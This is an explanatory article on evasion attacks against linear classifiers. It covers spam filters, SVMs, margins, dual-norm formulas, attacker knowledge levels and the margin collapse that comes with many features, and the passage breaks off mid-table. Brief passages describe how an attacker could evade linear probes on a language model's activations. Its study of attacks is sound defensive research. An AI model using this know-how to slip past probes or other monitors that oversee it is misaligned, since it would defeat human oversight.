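# Evasion attacks on linear classifiers: how much margin attackers remove with and without knowledge of the weights

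## Linear classifiers, margins and what the attacker knows

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a fixed number, adds the results, and flags the input if the total is greater than a threshold. A feature can be anything a program can turn into a number, such as how often a word occurs in an email, whether a file calls a certain system function, or how strongly one unit inside a neural network responds to a sentence. Engineers like these classifiers because they run fast, train quickly and do well on problems with many features, especially those involving text. In an evasion attack, someone changes a flagged input just enough to bring the total down to the threshold, while keeping whatever made the input worth sending. The difficulty depends on how far the input lies from the threshold and how much the attacker knows about the numbers the classifier multiplies by.

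In symbols, x is the list of features, w is the list of multipliers (the weight vector) and T is the threshold. The classifier flags x when w·x > T, where w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), an early study of attacks on spam filters, uses the same form.

A toy spam filter counts three words. "Free" has a weight of 2, "winner" a weight of 1, and "meeting" a weight of −2, because messages about meetings are rarely spam. The threshold is 1. A message with "free" twice, "winner" three times and no "meeting" scores 2×2 + 1×3 − 2×0 = 7, so the filter flags it. The inputs that score exactly 1 form a plane in the space of possible messages. This plane is the boundary, and the filter flags every message on the higher-scoring side.

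### Four classifiers with one form

Naive Bayes, the method behind many early spam filters, estimates how probable each word is in spam and in legitimate mail, treats the words as independent, and multiplies the probabilities together. Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) write the result as the log-odds that a message is spam, which is a starting value plus one term for each feature. Suppose "free" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. A message with the word gains ln(0.20/0.02), about 2.3, and a message without it gains ln(0.80/0.98), about −0.2. This is the same as giving the word's presence a weight of 2.5 and adding −0.2 to every message's score, a constant that can be included in the threshold.

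The threshold depends on the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake. If blocking a legitimate email does ten times the harm of letting a spam message through, the filter should flag a message only when its log-odds of being spam exceed ln 10, about 2.3.

Logistic regression, which text researchers often call maximum entropy, learns the weights directly from labelled examples. It adds a learned constant b to w·x and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve that gives a probability between 0 and 1. An attacker can ignore the curve because it always rises, so a probability above 0.9 is equivalent to w·x above ln 9 − b.

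A linear support vector machine (SVM) does not use probabilities. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, write its decision as the sign of w·x + b, so the threshold on w·x is −b. The SVM differs from other linear classifiers in how it chooses its weights. In the simplest case, it looks for the boundary that separates the two classes and lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

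The linear probe is the newest of these classifiers. Its features are the internal activations of a neural network, the numbers that the network's units compute as it processes a text. The arithmetic is the same as in the spam filter, but the attacker controls the features less directly. A spammer can type the word "meeting", whereas someone attacking a probe through a chat window has to find a text that moves the activations in the direction needed to evade it.

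So in all four cases, the attacker has to lower a weighted sum. The training method affects the attack only through the weights it produces.

### Score gap, margin, norm and budget

The score gap of a flagged input is w·x − T, the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold. For the toy message, it is 7 − 1 = 6. By itself, the gap is almost meaningless as a measure of safety, because doubling all the weights and the threshold raises it to 12 without changing any decision.

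The margin is the size of the smallest change that moves an input to the boundary, so it is measured in the attacker's units (words, pixels, bytes) rather than the classifier's. Measuring a change to several features at once requires a norm, and three are in common use. Suppose the spammer deletes both copies of "free" and adds one "meeting". The counts change by −2, 0 and +1, and the score falls by 4 + 2 = 6, which is exactly enough to reach the boundary.

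- The ℓ1 norm is the total change: 2 + 0 + 1 = 3.
- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance: √(4 + 0 + 1), about 2.2.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 2.

Adding three copies of "meeting" would also close the gap. This change has size 3 in all three norms, so it is as large as the first change in ℓ1 and larger in the other two. The appropriate norm depends on what limits the attacker. For a spammer who wants to edit as few words as possible, ℓ1 is roughly right. An attacker who can change every pixel of an image a little, but none of them a lot, faces an ℓ∞ limit. Lowd and Meek use a weighted ℓ1 distance, which can count changes to some features more than others, because deleting the name of the product hurts a sales pitch more than deleting most other words.

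In ℓ1 the toy message has a margin of 3: no single-word edit lowers the score by more than 2, and the gap is 6. If counts could take fractional values, the ℓ2 margin would be 2 and the ℓ∞ margin 1.2. (The ℓ∞ figure is easy to check. Shift each count by 1.2 in the helpful direction and the score falls by 2.4 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 6.)

Here, "margin" is a property of each flagged input, and some inputs have much more of it than others. In the SVM literature, the word usually means the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, which is a single number for the whole classifier.

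The attacker's budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker can make, measured by the same norm or cost function as the margin. A spammer can get the toy message through with a budget of four word edits but not with two. Budgets are finite because the changed input must still serve the attacker's purpose. As Dalvi and colleagues point out, a spammer will not edit an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product, and a malware author likewise needs a program that still runs.

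### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes an input after training and leaves the weights unchanged, while a poisoning attack corrupts the training data so that the algorithm learns bad weights.

The programmer John Graham-Cumming demonstrated real poisoning in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). He set up a naive Bayes filter that retrained itself on every message it classified, using its own verdicts as labels, and sent it spam messages whose body was a single random eight-letter word. Each new word diluted the filter's estimates for all the words that actually indicated spam. After 341,700 of these messages, the share of real spam that the filter caught had dropped from 99.80% to under 97%. The attack took all those messages to get 101 spams delivered, and Graham-Cumming himself called it impractical.

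Much of what people working on spam called "poisoning" at the time was evasion by the definition above, because adding innocent words to a spam message to get it past a trained filter doesn't change the training data. The distinction is less clear when a filter retrains on incoming mail, since a message that evades the filter may later become a training example.

### The origin in spam filtering

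Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, a decade before the better-known work on image-recognition networks. The first targets were linear spam filters. At that year's Spam Conference at MIT, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, the email filter he had written. In the first, he added random words to a short spam without any feedback, and 0.04% of the modified messages got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 spams to a single user, each with random words and a "web bug", a remote image that reports back to the sender when it loads. Whenever a message arrived, he trained a second Bayesian filter on its words. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam past the first filter. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, thought this too much effort against one person but possibly worthwhile against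 a large group sharing one filter. Also in 2004, Dalvi and colleagues worked out a spammer's best response to a naive Bayes filter, assuming the spammer knows every probability in the model. A year later, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and asked what an attacker could achieve by sending messages and observing which ones the filter flags.

### Levels of access

As research moved from attackers with full knowledge to attackers who query the classifier, researchers made a range of assumptions about the attacker's access. The table lists these from the most access to the least, with the toy filter as the target.

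| Access | What the attacker works from | What this looks like on the three-word filter |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights and the threshold | The attacker reads off 2, 1, −2 and the threshold of 1, and adds "meeting" three times |
| Score access | A numerical score for each query | The attacker adds one "meeting", sees the score fall from 7 to 5, and infers a weight of −2 |
| Label-only access | "Flagged" or "allowed" for each query | The attacker adds "meeting" once, twice, three times; only the third message gets through |
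| No queries | Data similar to the classifier's training data | The attacker collects spam and ordinary mail, trains a substitute classifier and plans the attack on that |

Score access and label-only access are the two kinds of black-box access. In both, the attacker does not know the weights and learns only from the classifier's answers. An attacker can get these answers without an official interface. Graham-Cumming used a web bug to get label-only access to a filter that was not designed to report anything to the sender.

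Terminology varies between authors. Biggio and Roli use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the features and the type of learning algorithm, but not the weights or the original training data, and who trains a substitute classifier on data from a similar source. Biggio and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge further, into the training set, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned weights, and feedback from the deployed classifier. An attacker can have almost any combination of these.

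Every row of the table assumes that the attacker has a working idea of the features, and this assumption matters a great deal. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that watches what a program does when it runs. An attacker who pads the file with code that never executes will have no effect on that detector, however many queries he sends. They therefore doubt that a "zero-knowledge" attack is ever entirely without knowledge, since the attacker must at least know what kind of change could affect the detector. Lowd and Meek similarly acknowledge that their own model, which lets the attacker query any combination of feature values, is an idealization.

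The order of the bottom two rungs is also less certain than it looks in the table. Good data can help an attacker more than a few yes-or-no answers, and an attacker may have both, using the classifier's answers to label the data. In December 2002 Paul Graham, an early champion of Bayesian filters, argued that spammers could never find the words that would get a message through, because the most innocent words (names of friends, terms from one's work) differ for every recipient. Graham-Cumming (2004), in the mailing-list post *spam classification breaker*, described testing something close to this without sending any mail. He looked at the uncommon words that appeared near his own email address on public pages and reported that around 40% of them were "pure ham", words his filter associated only with legitimate mail. He wrote that the method worked less well than his 10,000 messages but was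 practical. This is one person's report about one mailbox, so the 40% is not a reliable general figure, but it does show that an attacker can find some of a recipient's innocent words without querying the filter.

Researchers study white-box attacks mostly because they show the worst case, even though attackers rarely have full knowledge. Biggio and colleagues describe the perfect-knowledge setting as perhaps too pessimistic, but it gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance, since an attacker who knows less should not do better. A designer who relies on the weights staying secret also assumes that nobody will leak, steal or reconstruct them.

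### Margin collapse

"Margin collapse" has no settled technical definition. Here it means that the attacker's budget exceeds the margin of most flagged inputs. For example, five flagged messages might have ℓ1 margins of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 8 word edits. The margin has collapsed against a budget of 4, which exceeds four of these margins, but not against a budget of 2, which exceeds only one.

Collapse in this sense depends on the classifier, the inputs and the attacker. A filter can catch nearly all ordinary spam and still collapse against someone willing to edit four words, so its accuracy on unmodified mail is no guide to whether it will collapse. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers, where the one that is more accurate without an attack is less robust as the attack gets stronger.

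The margin of an input is the same whether or not the attacker knows the weights, but an attacker who doesn't know them uses edits less efficiently. A spammer who knows the toy filter's weights uses three edits on "meeting" and gets the message through. A spammer who guesses and deletes "winner" three times makes just as many edits, but the message still scores 4.

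## The smallest evading change when the weights are known

An attacker with white-box access can compute the smallest change that moves an input to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, this takes a single division, which a designer can also use to find the exact margin of every flagged input.

A classifier with two features, a and b, will serve as the example. It flags an input when 3a + 4b is greater than 10. The input (2, 2) scores 14, so its score gap is 4, and the attacker wants the smallest change that takes 4 off the score. (Landing on exactly 10 is enough, because the classifier flags only scores above the threshold.)

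### How far one unit of change can move the score

The attacker's change, δ, is a list with one entry per feature. The new score is w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ. The attacker controls only the second term, so the attack works when that term lowers the score by at least the gap.

How far can one unit of change move the score? The answer depends on the norm that measures the change, and mathematicians call it the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, defines it in just this way, as the largest value that w·z can take when z has size 1 or less. Doubling a change doubles its effect, so a change of size s lowers the score by at most s × ‖w‖\*. To close the gap, the attacker needs s × ‖w‖\* to be at least w·x − T. The smallest such s is the margin:

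margin = (w·x − T) / ‖w‖\*

This distance is exact, not just a lower bound, because some unit change always shifts the score by the maximum amount, and the attacker can scale that change to the required length. Doubling all the weights and the threshold leaves the margin unchanged because the dual norm and the score gap both double.

It remains to find the dual norm for each of the three usual norms.

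- With ℓ1, one unit of change is an allowance that the attacker splits among the features. Whatever goes to a lowers the score at a rate of 3, and whatever goes to b at a rate of 4. A mixture gives something between 3 and 4, so the attacker should spend everything on b. The dual norm is the largest weight, ignoring signs: ‖w‖∞ = 4.
- With ℓ∞, every feature may move by one unit at the same time, and moving one doesn't use up any of the allowance for another. The attacker moves them all in the helpful direction. The dual norm is the sum of the weights, again ignoring signs: ‖w‖₁ = 3 + 4 = 7.
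- With ℓ2, the useful fact is that w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine is never more than 1, and it reaches 1 when the two point the same way. The dual norm is the ordinary length of w: ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5.

So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ swap places, while ℓ2 is its own dual.

### The best attack in each norm

The margins of (2, 2) are therefore 4/5 = 0.8 in ℓ2, 4/7 (about 0.57) in ℓ∞ and 4/4 = 1 in ℓ1. The best direction differs for each norm, and substitution confirms each margin.

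Under the ℓ2 norm, the attacker moves the input in the direction opposite the weight vector. Dividing the weight vector (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), so a step of 0.8 lowers a by 0.48 and b by 0.64. The new input, (1.52, 1.36), scores 4.56 + 5.44 = 10.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker moves every feature by the same amount, down if its weight is positive and up if its weight is negative. Here both features go down by 4/7, to (10/7, 10/7), and the score becomes 30/7 + 40/7 = 10.

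Under the ℓ1 norm, the attacker changes only the feature with the largest weight. Lowering b by 1 gives (2, 1), which scores 6 + 4 = 10.

| Attack | New input | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only b | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move against the weight vector | (1.52, 1.36) | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lower both features equally | (1.43, 1.43) | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

All three attacks reach the same boundary, and which of them is smallest depends only on the norm. Chan (2020), in *Machine Learning I Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, derives the ℓ∞ attack correctly but then remarks that its direction is not optimal because the ℓ2 direction is faster. That is true for straight-line distance, where the ℓ∞ attack, which changes every feature by the same amount, needs 0.81 and the ℓ2 attack needs 0.80. For an attacker with a limit on the change to each feature, the ℓ∞ attack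 is smaller, needing 0.57 compared with 0.64 for the ℓ2 attack.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove the margin formula by growing a ball around the input until it touches the boundary. The ball's shape explains the three directions. With two features, the ℓ2 ball is round and touches the boundary at the foot of the perpendicular from the input. The ℓ∞ ball is a square and touches first at a corner, where every feature has moved by the same amount. The ℓ1 ball is a diamond and touches first at a tip, where only one feature has moved.

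The proof covers every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) takes the attack direction for each norm from a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis. The attacker moves each feature against the sign of its weight, by an amount proportional to |wᵢ| raised to the power q − 1. For q = 2, the amounts are proportional to the sizes of the weights. For q = 1, the power is zero, so the amounts are equal. As q grows, the change concentrates on the feature with the largest weight, and the attack approaches the single-feature one.

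On real data the ℓ∞ attack can be devastating. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it made mistakes on 1.6% of them. They then shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The error rate rose to 99%. Since no other change within that limit could do more damage, the result also measures the margins: nearly every digit had an ℓ∞ margin of 0.25 or less, which is margin collapse against that budget. The budget isn't absurdly large, either. Each pixel in these images roughly means "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits after the change. (Part of the explanation is that small shifts add up over hundreds of pixels.)

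An attacker can go past the boundary. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, point out that a defender can easily block an input that only just crosses it by adjusting the threshold slightly. Their attacker uses the whole budget to lower the score as far as possible. For a linear classifier this needs no new calculation, because the direction that reaches the boundary soonest also goes furthest past it. A budget of ε lowers the score by ε × ‖w‖\*, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2 can lower the score of (2, 2) from 14 to 4.

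### The score drop in any other direction

Attackers who don't know the weights will usually move in a somewhat wrong direction, and the ℓ2 case gives a simple price for the error. Let θ be the angle between the attacker's move and the direction that lowers the score fastest, which is straight against w. A move of ℓ2 length ε then has this effect:

score drop = ε × ‖w‖₂ × cos θ

The formula is the cosine fact from above with the sign reversed, so that a drop counts as positive. An attacker who has white-box access and can change every feature can choose a direction with cos θ = 1. In any other direction, the attacker has to travel the margin divided by cos θ.

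In the example, lowering only b gives a cosine of 4/5, so the attacker needs a move of 0.8/0.8 = 1. Lowering only a gives a cosine of 3/5 and needs a move of 0.8/0.6, about 1.33, which takes the input to (0.67, 2), where the score is 2 + 8 = 10. Lowering both features equally gives a cosine of 0.99, so this move is hardly worse than one chosen with the weights known. Lowering a by 4 for every 3 added to b gives a cosine of zero, so the move runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it.

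Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the same quantity for an attacker who plans the attack on a substitute classifier. They divide the damage from this attack by the damage from a white-box attack of the same ℓ2 length, and show that the ratio equals the cosine of the angle between the two classifiers' gradients. A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes. For the score of a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector, so the ratio depends only on the angle between the target's weights and the substitute's. For nonlinear classifiers the result is approximate, because the derivation treats the loss as linear near the input.

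The cosine applies to ℓ2, and Demontis and colleagues note that the measure changes somewhat for other norms. The norm also determines what an attacker needs to know about the weights. In ℓ∞ the best attack uses only their signs, so anyone who guesses that both weights in 3a + 4b are positive can carry it out without knowing whether they are 3 and 4 or 1 and 100. In ℓ1 the attacker needs to know only which weight is largest in absolute value and its sign. In this example, changing a instead of b still achieves three-quarters of the best possible drop.

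### When the attacker cannot change everything

All of this assumes that the attacker can move any feature any distance in either direction, but real features have limits. A pixel can't be darker than black, and a word can't appear a negative number of times. The attacker must then find the nearest point on the boundary that is also inside the permitted range. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) uses this calculation as a step in its attack.

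Suppose that b cannot go below 1.5. The attacker then can't use any of the three best attacks on (2, 2), because they all take b below that limit. The attacker can lower b by only 0.5, which removes 2 from the gap, and must lower a by 2/3 to remove the other 2. The margin grows from 0.8 to 0.83 in ℓ2, from 0.57 to 0.67 in ℓ∞, and from 1 to 1.17 in ℓ1.

A more drastic limit applies when the attacker can add to features but never subtract from them. Only features with negative weights are then useful. The classifier 3a + 4b has none, so an attacker starting from (2, 2) cannot evade it with any budget. In the three-word spam filter, only "meeting" has a negative weight, so the spammer's smallest attack on the toy message is to add "meeting" three times. The margin becomes 3 in all three norms, up from 2 in ℓ2 and 1.2 in ℓ∞. The ℓ1 attacker is unaffected, because adding "meeting" was already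 one of the best moves. The ℓ2 attacker has a cosine of only 2/3 despite knowing every weight.

PDF files impose a restriction of this kind. Removing an embedded object tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy because the format lets anyone append a new version of the document. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors that count how often each of about 100 structural keywords appears in a file, and they allowed only additions. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, half for training and half for testing, and set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files. An attacker who knew the weights could almost always get past a linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords.

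The attack repeatedly added the keyword whose weight most helped evasion, which in most cases was "/Linearized". It would have moved to the next best keyword only when the count reached a cap of 100, but the experiment allowed at most 50 additions, so a keyword starting near zero never reached the cap. The method is the ℓ1 attack from the two-feature example with additions only. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the best feature at the start remains the best after every step.

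### Features that are present or absent

Many detectors record only whether a feature is present, such as a certain word in an email or a program's request for a certain permission. The attacker can then add or delete a feature but not adjust it. Deleting a feature with a positive weight, or adding one with a negative weight, lowers the score by the size of the weight. Any other flip raises the score or leaves it unchanged.

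If all flips are equally hard to make, the attacker makes the helpful ones in order of how much they lower the score, largest first, until the gap closes. This greedy method is optimal because no set of k flips lowers the score more than the first k in this order. The choice of norm matters little here, as *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) notes about its own use of ℓ2. A set of k flips has an ℓ1 size of k and an ℓ2 size of √k, so making one small makes the other small. The exception is ℓ∞, in which any number of flips has size 1.

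Unequal costs make the problem harder. Suppose a message has a score gap of 6 and the spammer has three possible edits. Deleting the product's name lowers the score by 5 and costs 3, because it spoils the advertisement. Deleting "winner" and adding "meeting" each lower the score by 3 and cost 2. The greedy attacker starts with the product's name, which gives the largest drop both in total and per unit of cost, and then needs one of the other edits, for a total cost of 5. Making only the other two edits closes the gap exactly, for a total cost of 4.

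This is a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with the most valuable collection of objects that stays within a weight limit. Here the objects are the edits the spammer leaves out. All three edits together lower the score by 11, which is 5 more than necessary, so the spammer can skip edits that together lower it by up to 5, and wants to save as much as possible by doing so. Skipping the product's name saves 3, and skipping either of the others saves 2.

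The knapsack decision problem is NP-complete, as *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) notes in proving another hardness result, so no known method is fast on every instance. This gives a defender very little protection. *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* (2024) notes that dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from smaller limits, is efficient when the limit is bounded, and it reports no difficulty on network problems of moderate size. Dynamic programming is also efficient for a spammer choosing among a few hundred words when the size of each change is a small whole number. An approximate answer would also suffice, since a message can get past the filter even if the change isn't the smallest possible.

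Unequal costs create the knapsack problem only when edits are indivisible. If the attacker can adjust features continuously and each feature has a fixed cost per unit, the best choice is to change the feature with the largest weight per unit of cost. For example, if changing b costs twice as much as changing a, the attacker starting at (2, 2) compares 3/1 with 4/2 and lowers a by 4/3, at a cost of 4/3.

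When the rules about which edits are possible are more complicated, finding the smallest evading change requires a search. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, represent each version of the input the attacker could produce as a point in a network, and each edit as a link with a cost. The best attack is the lowest-cost path to a version that the classifier allows. Searching in every direction soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows, so they use A\*, a standard algorithm that first explores the points with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. The path it finds is guaranteed to have the lowest cost if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost.

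The dual-norm formula gives that estimate. An attacker restricted to certain edits can't do better than one who can change the input freely, so the continuous margin never exceeds the distance the restricted attacker must move the input. In the two-feature example, if a and b must be whole numbers, the nearest allowed input to (2, 2) that evades the classifier is (2, 1), at a distance of 1 in all three norms, while the formula gives 0.8, 0.57 and 1. A designer can still rely on the formula even though it can underestimate the distance, because an input whose continuous margin is larger than the attacker's budget is also safe against the restricted attacker.

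The same calculation can also help the people being classified. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) uses integer programming to list the changes that would reverse a linear classifier's decision about a person while minimizing a cost function. This function depends on how the rest of the population is distributed, so it rises steeply when a feature is raised near the top of its range.

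### Why the method is only approximate for neural networks

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's training loss at the input and moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For logistic regression, the gradient is the weight vector multiplied by a single number, so its signs either all match those of the weights or are all reversed, depending on the true class. The method is therefore exactly the best ℓ∞ attack on logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues state and *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) derives again.

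For a neural network, the gradient at the input describes the network only near that input. Suppose we add a unit of a kind common in neural networks to the earlier classifier, 3a + 4b. The unit does nothing until b falls below 1.5, and then it adds 10 × (1.5 − b) to the score. At (2, 2) the unit is off, so the gradient is still (3, 4), the score is still 14, and the formula still gives an ℓ∞ margin of 4/7. But when the attacker lowers both features by 4/7, b drops to 1.43, the unit switches on, and the score is 10.71, so the classifier still flags the input. The true margin is 2/3, which cannot be determined from the gradient at the starting point.

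In general, the largest increase in the loss equals ε times the dual norm of the gradient, plus an error of o(ε), according to *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). This means the error becomes negligible compared with ε as ε shrinks to zero, but it doesn't limit the error at the attacker's actual budget. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* states that finding the smallest evading change is NP-hard for networks in general.

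One remedy is DeepFool, which Chan presents as a direct extension of the linear ℓ2 attack. It computes the nearest boundary point as if the network were linear, moves there, then repeats the calculation with the new gradient. On the modified example, the first step goes to (1.52, 1.36), where the score is 11.4. The gradient there is (3, −6), so the second step raises b again. Later steps correct the errors of earlier ones, but the method doesn't guarantee the smallest change.

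Researchers dispute how much this matters for real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and their one-step attack made a network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits at ε = 0.25. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of near-linearity by computing every piece along the straight line from an image to its altered version. If the explanation were literally true, each line would stay within one piece. The lines crossed many pieces, and typically more than lines of the same length in random directions did. Along the way, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average.

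That figure shows that a network's gradient is a poor guide to its margin, but it doesn't show that the attack is weak. Sotoudeh and Thakur looked at altered images that the network misclassified, so in those cases the starting gradient was good enough to get across the boundary.

Dohmatob observes that results for linear classifiers also apply to features from a frozen network if the attacker can alter those features directly. The exact formula would therefore apply to a linear probe inside a language model, with the probe's weights as w, if the attacker could edit the activations. An attacker who can only type text must change the activations through the network, and has only local approximations for that step.

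## How small margins become with many features and strict thresholds

The worked examples had two or three features. Real classifiers often have thousands, and their margins can be much smaller than their accuracy suggests. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 features, half with a weight of 0.01 and half with a weight of −0.01, and an input has a score gap of 2. The weight vector has length 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the ℓ2 margin is 2. The absolute values of the weights add up to 100, so the ℓ∞ margin is only 2/100 = 0.02. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.02 in the helpful direction changes the score by 0.0002 per feature, which adds up to 2 across all 10,000 features.

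Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that when every feature moves by ε in the direction that helps the attacker, the score changes by ε times the number of features times the average size of a weight. More features therefore mean a larger total change in the score, even though no feature moves by more than ε.

### Random noise and aligned changes

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each feature moves up or down by 0.02. Most of the effects cancel. The sum of 10,000 independent steps of ±0.0002 has a standard deviation of 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, so the score typically moves by about 0.02, while the aligned change moves it by 2. Both changes have the same size in every ℓp norm (0.02 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2) and differ only in direction. The cosine with the weight vector is 1 for the aligned change and typically about 0.01 in magnitude for the random one.

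Repeated attempts won't help, because the gap is 100 standard deviations wide. The noise would have to grow to about ±0.86 per feature, or 43 times the ℓ∞ margin, to have even a 1% chance of evading the classifier.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) prove in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that, for any linear classifier with d features, random noise has to be longer than the ℓ2 margin by a factor proportional to √d to change the label. In their example with 2,500 features and noise that succeeds 1% of the time, the factor is at least 15. A classifier can therefore pass a test with heavy random noise and still have tiny margins. Training on such noise also didn't help much in the one neural network where Goodfellow and colleagues tried it. After training with random shifts of ±0.25 per pixel, the network misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with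 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

When the noise is limited per feature, the factor depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its weights. Franceschi and colleagues show that it is roughly ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is 100 in the example. For a weight vector with 10,000 entries and a random direction, it is about 80. If a single feature has all the weight, the factor falls to about 1, because noise on that feature is nearly as effective as an attack.

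An attacker may also have partial control over the direction of the change. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can choose the best change within k randomly selected directions, and finds that this attacker needs about √(d/k) times the ℓ2 margin. When d = 10,000, the factor is 10 for k = 100, compared with 100 for a single random direction.

### Whether the number of features is to blame

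The example held the score gap at 2, but Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that extra features normally increase the score as well as the attacker's effect on it, so the ratio between them stays the same. To test this, they enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear SVM on each. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, even though the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

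They also constructed a problem with large margins from images of 100×100 pixels, which gives 10,000 features. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half gray, changing each of its 5,000 pixels by about 0.5. The resulting image also looks halfway between the classes to a person.

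So a large number of features lets a classifier be accurate using very weak evidence from each one, but doesn't shrink the margin by itself. Return to the first example and suppose that among harmful inputs each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is only 0.02 to the harmful side of the boundary. No single feature is much use, but the combined score has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 2 above the threshold, so the classifier catches 97.7% of harmful inputs. An attacker has to cancel only 0.02 per feature, one-fiftieth of its standard deviation, to bring the average harmful input to the boundary. Enlarging an image adds pixels without adding any evidence of this kind, which is why Tanay and Griffin saw no effect.

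Fawzi and colleagues give an example in which accuracy is perfect but the margin is tiny. Each image contains one line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second, and every pixel is very slightly brighter in the first class. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels is always right. With the brightness offset they chose, its ℓ2 margin is 0.1 at every image size, and no error-free linear classifier has a larger one. They also prove more generally that if the two classes are equally common and the threshold is zero, the average margin of an error-free linear classifier is at most half the distance between the class means.

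A classifier can fall well short of that limit. Suppose harmful inputs have a = 1, harmless ones have a = −1, and a second feature, b, is 0 in all the data. The rules a > 0 and a + 10b > 0 agree on every example. The first has an ℓ2 margin of 1, while the second has a margin of 1/√101, about 0.1, because an attacker can change b even though it is always 0 in the data. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting, and it can make margins arbitrarily small without affecting accuracy.

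The number of features also affects how much data it takes to find good weights. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, study data for which some linear classifier makes no errors and keeps every example farther than the attacker's budget from the boundary. With n training examples, a standard SVM can reach an expected error proportional to 1/n, whatever the number of features. But if examples that the attacker can push across the boundary also count as errors, every training method has some data set of this kind on which the expected error is at least proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features. The dependence on d disappears if the classes are farther apart than the budget requires, so this effect, too, comes more from weak separation than from the number of features alone.

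### From one input to a population

How many harmful inputs get through depends on how their margins are distributed. Suppose the features of a harmful input are independent and Gaussian, each with its own mean and the same standard deviation σ. The ℓ2 margin, (w·x − T)/‖w‖₂, is then also Gaussian, because it is a weighted sum of the features minus a constant. Its mean, m, is the distance from the class mean to the boundary. Its standard deviation is σ, because w·x has standard deviation σ‖w‖₂ and the formula divides by ‖w‖₂. If the margin is negative, the classifier allows the input even without an attack.

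A white-box attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε succeeds whenever the margin is ε or less. Dohmatob uses the same step to define error under attack. The miss rate is therefore

miss rate = P(margin ≤ ε) = Φ((ε − m)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. For a classifier with m = 3σ, the formula gives:

| Attacker's ℓ2 budget | Miss rate |
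|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.13% |
| 1σ | 2.3% |
| 2σ | 16% |
| 3σ | 50% |
| 4σ | 84% |

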